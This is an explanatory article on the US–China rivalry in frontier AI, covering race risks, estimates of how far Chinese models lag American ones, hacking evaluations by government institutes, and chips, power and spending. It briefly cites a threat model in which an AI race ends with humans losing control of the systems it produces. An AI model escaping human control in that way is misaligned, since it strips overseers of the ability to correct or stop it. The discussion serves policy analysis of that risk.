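# Silicon Valley and China as the leading developers of AGI, and the risks of a race to superintelligence

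## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of the American companies are based in or near Silicon Valley, in northern California. Several of them have long said they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has stated the same goal.

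Many politicians, executives and researchers draw a larger claim from this, that these two groups of developers are closer to AGI than anyone else, that they are competing to get there, and that the competition raises the odds of some very bad outcomes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three of these outcomes in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: the country that sets off a race may lose it, the race may lead to war, and humans may lose control of the AI systems it produces. Another possible outcome is that a state builds a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field) for warfare. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect something close to this. They argue that leaders will want AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems are likely to be built at the direction of states that want more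 influence abroad, and states that care less about power will lose ground to those that care more. They base this argument on incentives and do not describe an existing programme.

One part of the claim can be true while another is false. Chinese firms could be second in the world at building AI while their government has no plan to reach AGI before the United States. Rendall and colleagues take roughly this position. They think a race would be extremely dangerous and doubt that China has joined one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already written that they did not believe a race to AGI was under way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out a different doubt, that the existing AGI race is among companies, most of them American.

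### Terms

AGI differs from earlier AI in its breadth. AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. An AGI could audit a company's accounts and repair its software, doing both jobs as well as the staff. The terms "most cognitive work" and "skilled" leave room for judgement, so estimates of when AGI will arrive vary. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

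Superintelligence lies well beyond AGI. A system that planned better than every general staff and did better research than every university would qualify, but a chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not, because it has no skill outside chess. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly if AI systems took over AI research and each generation helped build a better one, a process called an intelligence explosion.

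A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from being one now. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model behaves. DeepSeek cannot recall a copy of R1 that someone has already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can cut off a ChatGPT user because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Open-weight models are less open than the term "open source" suggests, since their developers often keep the training data to themselves.

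Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which developers install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Elon Musk's company xAI, for instance, began operating its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with about 100,000 chips from the American designer Nvidia.

In the strict sense, a race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will arrive first, though people use the word for almost any competition. A company is racing if it cuts its safety testing from two months to two weeks because a rival is about to release a model, but only competing if it releases a model on the date it chose a year earlier. The fear can be mistaken, and sometimes only one side is racing. The United States began its atomic bomb project believing that Germany might get the weapon first, and found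 out late in the war that the German effort had not come close.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a country may build a missile shield only to protect its cities, but the shield weakens its rival's deterrent, so the rival builds more missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to create an especially severe security dilemma. If leaders believe the first superintelligence could let its owner dominate everyone else (a "decisive strategic advantage"), each side's research programme threatens the other whatever its purpose. Rendall and colleagues also think American talk of a race could push China into one it has not yet entered.

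### Who the developers are

"Silicon Valley" is loose shorthand for the American companies at the frontier of AI. Google and Meta are in the Valley, which lies south of San Francisco, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices in the city. Google DeepMind, which makes Google's AI models, began as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, but its head office is still in London.

Most of the computers are elsewhere too. Besides xAI's site in Tennessee, OpenAI has a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Meta is building one in Louisiana. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest backers of these companies, are from the Seattle area. Nvidia designs its chips in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, but has most of them made in Taiwan, which is relevant to the risk of war.

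| Developer | Home | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Makes ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Makes the Claude models; former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 |
| Google | Mountain View, California (Google DeepMind: London) | Makes the Gemini models and designs AI chips of its own |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Owns Facebook and Instagram; became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models |
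| xAI | Palo Alto, California (SpaceX: Texas) | Makes the Grok models; Musk's rocket company SpaceX took it over in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Makes open-weight models, among them R1; grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Makes the Kimi models, many of them open-weight |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Runs online shopping and cloud computing businesses; makes the Qwen models |
| Zhipu | Beijing | Makes the GLM models; grew out of Tsinghua University and uses the name Z.ai abroad |
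| Huawei | Shenzhen | Designs the Ascend chips, China's main substitute for Nvidia's |

The claim also pairs an industry, Silicon Valley, with a state, China. A state has an army and a foreign policy, so it makes sense to ask whether it wants to dominate its rivals. OpenAI and Moonshot want customers and investors, and each worries at least as much about competitors at home as about those across the Pacific. "China wants to reach AGI first" may be true of a few company founders in Hangzhou and Beijing and false of the Communist Party leadership, or the reverse, and statements about what "America" wants are ambiguous in the same way.

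### How the rivalry came to be seen

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set targets for China to catch up with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It treated AI as an industry, a science and a tool of government and defence, and gave no date for AGI. Its effect abroad came largely from the 2030 target. American analysts who had thought of China as a follower in computing now knew when its government meant to lead.

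A year later, Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* (2018) described the rivalry in its now familiar form, as one between Silicon Valley and China. Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China and then become an investor there, argued that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, had already supplied the big scientific breakthrough, and that success would now go to whoever applied it fastest. He thought this favoured China because it had enormous amounts of data from mobile apps and payments, combative entrepreneurs and a helpful government. The book moved attention from the Chinese state to Chinese companies and presented them as the equals of the American ones. However, it was about products and jobs, and Lee did not expect AGI soon.

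Events in late 2022 undercut his forecast. The US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, when Chinese companies had no comparable product ready. Progress now seemed to depend on research and compute, where the United States was stronger, and many Western commentators came to believe that China was years behind. They also began to discuss AGI as something governments might compete for. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

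DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, changed the estimate of how far China was behind Silicon Valley. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had first shown o1 in September 2024, so on that measure the lag (the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other matching it) was about four months. DeepSeek also released the weights for free. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. Part of the shock came from misreading a figure of under $6 million as the full cost of R1. The figure was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of the model R1 was built on, and it left out earlier research and the purchase of the chips.

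By mid-2025, politicians of both parties in Washington were talking about a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators from a hearing that May. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Two months later, the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. None of these phrases specifies what the winner would gain. Cruz and Cantwell could have meant market share, military power or AGI, and a listener could easily take them to mean all three.

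### "Super intelligence" as the American government's word for AI

Since September 2026, the word "superintelligence" has been easier to misread, because the US government has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI. President Donald Trump announced on 22 September that official American documents would use the term, as Walker reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). He had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". He signed the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September.

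The order requires agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law: roughly, a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings, which includes an email spam filter. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a separate definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to consider.

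The older meaning is still in use. On 23 September, one day after Trump's announcement, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by two progressive members of Congress to outlaw superintelligence. They meant one type of very advanced AI, but under the definition in Trump's order, a ban with the same wording would also cover spam filters. Developers also use the older meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that humanity could keep control of a "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Giella also quotes a post on X by Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, who predicted that from next year Congress will use "SI" only for a model at or near the high bar of superintelligence.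 California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

Federal agencies mix the two sets of terms. Giella found that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 projects on one list in that announcement have "AI" in their names. The projects are research tools for fields such as chemistry and geology.

The confusion extends to diplomacy. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the White House said that he and Trump had agreed to use the new term and had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes from the official fact sheet. The Hong Kong China News Agency's (香港中通社) *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry says it respects the American wording, which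 is less than adopting it. China's list of summit results calls the same talks an "artificial intelligence dialogue". The two presidents had agreed to talk about AI, but someone who read only the American text might think they had opened negotiations over machines far cleverer than people.

So in an official American text written after September 2026, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general unless the passage clearly describes abilities beyond those of humans. Spelling can help distinguish the two meanings, since the government writes the term as two capitalized words and the industry usually writes it as one lowercase word. Journalists do not follow this distinction, though, and the headline of Giella's article spells the government's term as one word.

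## How far apart American and Chinese models are

On one widely used set of tests, China's leading open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model in early December 2026. Other recent estimates range from two to ten months. The estimates differ mostly because the evaluators compared different models and used different tests.

### Measuring a lag

Evaluators measure the lag by scoring a Chinese model on a set of tests and counting the time since an American model first reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first American model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026, 93 days before the calculation on 3 December.

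The lag depends on the end date used. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. But it had unveiled the model on 23 October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, which gives a lag of 52 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops, so figures from launch day make China look closest.

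Raschka used the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and K3.1 Pro now scores 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These scores come from different versions of the index, so the one-point difference doesn't measure how much Moonshot's models improved in those six months.

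Some press figures measure the gap in score rather than time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. On the Progress Index in December, K3.1 Pro was 8% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and three months behind. On a test where every good model scores above 95%, a gap of 3% could represent a year's work.

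### Current estimates

The lag in cybersecurity is longer than the one Raschka gives. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A month before, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

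The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a May report, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Since the change in official vocabulary, the center's abbreviation has been CAISSI, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

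CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model therefore succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The American model closest in ability to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

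In July, CAISI published a fuller report on GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability. Those dates imply lags of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, with compatible results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them.

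The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a week after its launch in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and doesn't estimate a lag in months. In one test, models were given a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and had to build the most powerful attack they could. K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

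K3.1 Pro has done better. AISI found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three newer simulated networks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be luck. Neither finished the hardest network. The result suggests that Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months may already be out of date, though three networks are a small sample.

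Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from the testing organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that open models lag closed models by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

| Evaluator | Published | Chinese model | Subject of the tests | Lag |
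|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months (2 when the weights came out) |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

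The estimates disagree partly because they were made at different times. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate a week before Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro, so Epoch and Raschka were looking at different models as well as different skills. CAISI's figures are even older. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that American government testing of Chinese models is slow and sporadic. The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months.

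However, timing cannot explain why estimates differ for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, puts it 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag in its records. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight.

The choice of tests accounts for much of this. A developer can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the questions, and the score then overstates what the model can do on unfamiliar work. CAISI therefore includes tests that the public cannot see. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden checks, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 78%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 90% and 96%. Similarly, Zhipu placed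 GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. That is some reason to doubt that it chose tests to make China look bad, even though it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by announcing that "American AI dominates", as NIST reported. Another analysis is consistent with CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

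This need not mean that Chinese developers cheat. Public tests are often older and easier, so the strongest models all score near the top and a real difference in ability shows up as only two or three points. Private tests may also favour American models slightly. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own computers but sends its questions to closed models over the internet, so a company like OpenAI receives the questions and DeepSeek does not. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) discusses whether that model's results are real, given how small it is, and suggests that the simplest explanation is that Zhipu is very good at its job. Distillation could also raise a model's scores on familiar tasks more than on difficult hacking.

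The measured gap also depends on how much is spent per task. A reasoning model often does better if it writes more before answering, but the extra text costs money. This text is measured in tokens, which are chunks usually shorter than a word. According to Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. A Chinese model that needs twice as much text to match an American model's score ranks level with it but is less efficient. CAISI caps tokens, which penalises models that write at length. Capping dollars instead would change the order again, since DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare them.

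In the cybersecurity comparisons, CAISI and AISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see everything the models could do, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. For someone who wants to attack a network, the gap between American and Chinese models may therefore be smaller in practice than in the official scores. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, AISI found.

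### Open models and Chinese models

Raschka, Epoch AI and Mozilla compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is roughly a comparison between China and the United States, because in 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed models were American. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers wanted. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the best American attempt so far. By Raschka's count, it was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December.

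According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open model to come near the frontier was Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so a chart of the "open" lag that goes back that far starts with an American company. The estimate also leaves out a Chinese company's best model if it is closed, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was in 2025. If such a model is ahead of the open ones, the estimate overstates China's lag.

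"The American frontier" is a simplification, because it means whichever American company is ahead at the time. Franzen reports that in October Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Moonshot was then behind Anthropic on that measure, but a lag calculated against OpenAI alone would have been negative.

### Models that companies have not released

All these estimates rely on release dates, but a company may have used a model internally for months before releasing it. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, while a Chinese lab finishes an equally good model on 1 July and releases it on 1 August. Outsiders would see a lag of three months, although the Chinese lab finished its model six months after the American one.

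The real lag equals the measured lag, plus the time the American lab waited, minus the time the Chinese lab waited. In the example, that is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months, where the four months and the one month are made-up numbers. Equal waits would cancel out, and if the Chinese lab waited longer, the measured lag would be too large.

Few companies publish when they finish a model, so outsiders cannot apply the correction with any confidence. But a company that is behind has a reason to release quickly, since its model will look dated within months. Chinese companies have sometimes delayed releasing weights, but not for long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The real lag is therefore probably longer than the measured one, by an unknown amount. Unreleased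 models matter most if AI starts to speed up AI research, because a lab can use a model for its own research without ever selling access to it.

### How the lag has moved since early 2025

China appears to be catching up much faster on a chart that begins with DeepSeek's V3 model than on one that begins with its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3, released in late December 2024, almost ten months behind. R1 followed less than four weeks later and was only 130 days behind, by Raschka's count.

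After R1, estimates of the gap in general ability rose and fell without a clear trend. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind on average, and it later found a gap of four months for January to May 2026. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the best Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American ones. In cybersecurity the gap shrank. UK AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months for the models of spring 2026.

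In June 2026, a software founder extended the apparent trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, did not believe it. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat throughout, at just under five months, and he noted that much of the total improvement had come in coding. On the day of the forecast, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days.

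Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026 was the biggest shock since R1. American officials had been taking comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. The headline overstated the result, because K3 was still 95 days behind by Raschka's count when its weights came out. A week after the launch, the British and American institutes also found it well short of the best models at hacking.

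K3 may still be better evidence of lasting strength than R1 was. Interconnects attributes R1 to DeepSeek's speed in switching to reasoning models, and K3 to steady work on familiar ingredients such as data and algorithms. Steady work is easier for a company to repeat than a fast switch, and Moonshot repeated it within four months, releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the frontier.

Some observers expect the lag to grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. No general estimate from late 2026 shows such a lag yet.

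### Whether anyone else is close

Mistral, which former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is the usual candidate for third place. The Next Web reported that in late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro has three trillion, though size is a poor guide to ability.

Raschka's ranking puts an upper limit on Large 4's score. Five weeks after its release, K3.1 Pro still led every open-weight model on the Progress Index. If Artificial Analysis had tested Large 4 by then, Large 4 scored no higher than 337 and was at least 93 days behind the American frontier. Mistral's actual lag could be four months or twelve. At four months, Mistral would be nearly as close to the frontier as Moonshot, and the claim that only two countries count would look weak.

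Other rankings support the claim but don't settle it. According to Artificial Analysis, the three best open-weight models in April 2026 came from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Interconnects noted that when K3 came out in July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above it on the Intelligence Index. Both lists cover only the top models, so they show who leads but not how far behind the next country is.

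Developers outside the United States and China often have other aims. Cohere in Canada sells mainly to businesses, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the open-weight Falcon models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the training data and code along with the weights, which the leading Chinese developers do not do. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based there but is controlled by Google.

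The evidence supports the claim about the first two places, but there is little evidence of how far behind the third is. A country can also have a nearly current model without having a frontier developer. The French or South Korean government could download K3.1 Pro and, by the same calculation, be three months behind, but it would depend on Moonshot for the next model.

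## Chips, electricity and money behind each side

The American lead is much larger in hardware than in models. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is growing, since the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

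Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, counts as one, and a chip with twice its arithmetic speed counts as two. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million.

### Chip design

Epoch AI compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chip plans and found that Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950. At a higher precision, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to widen from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027. It doesn't expect Huawei to have a chip close to the B200, an Nvidia chip from late 2024, until late 2028.

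Price narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes that the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips would have equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, often limits how fast a model can write text for users.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next system joins 8,192. At that size, distant chips have to share links, so performance depends on software that keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek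 went back to Nvidia's chips.

Iluvatar CoreX, one of Huawei's Chinese competitors, has reported that its Tiangai 300 outperforms Nvidia's H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with better memory, so if those measures are representative, this would put Iluvatar a few years behind Nvidia.

### Chip manufacture

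The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's newest ones. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. US export controls stop SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

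SMIC's factories are not the tightest limit on Huawei, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 of them. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)

The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory dies stacked on top of each other beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

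Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute. With Chinese HBM alone, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

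The United States has weak points in chip manufacturing too. Nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, are packaged in Taiwan. China supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

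### Data centres

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China but has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI worked out this figure mainly from satellite images. The number, type and size of the cooling units on and around each building show how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. They left out one of the site's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers.

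Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that three of the four remaining buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use, to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, they estimated the site's total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

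Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the American site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as Horinger. The confidence interval for Horinger alone would allow any ratio from 8 to 31. The estimate for Colossus 2 has also changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists it at 1.5 million, which would raise the ratio to about 18 and lower Horinger's capacity to about 5% of Colossus 2's.

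Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye name two others that probably match or slightly exceed it, and an earlier Epoch AI table lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That would still be less than an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's huge power construction programme could help it narrow the gap in AI. American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with about 140 in China, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so its data centres used between 1 and 2% of the national supply, compared with 4 or 5% for American ones.

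American developers have trouble getting power quickly. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego's average of about 800, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. xAI installed its own gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

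China needs some of its spare electricity to make up for inefficient chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the Horinger site runs on 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 runs on 946. The American site uses 5.6 times as much power but gets 14 times as much compute, or about 2.5 times as much per megawatt. To match Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency, Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. Huawei would also need almost 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, but it had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

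### Capital

American companies also spend far more. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. By October 2026, the four companies' plans totaled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

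Chinese developers also get less compute for their money. Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, and that of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Chinese developers have less income to spend on compute, too. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

China has a chip shortage that more money would not fix soon, because Huawei already can't meet demand. American companies can buy the chips, but they have to find enough electricity and keep persuading investors to pay for it all.

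### From a compute gap to a lag in years

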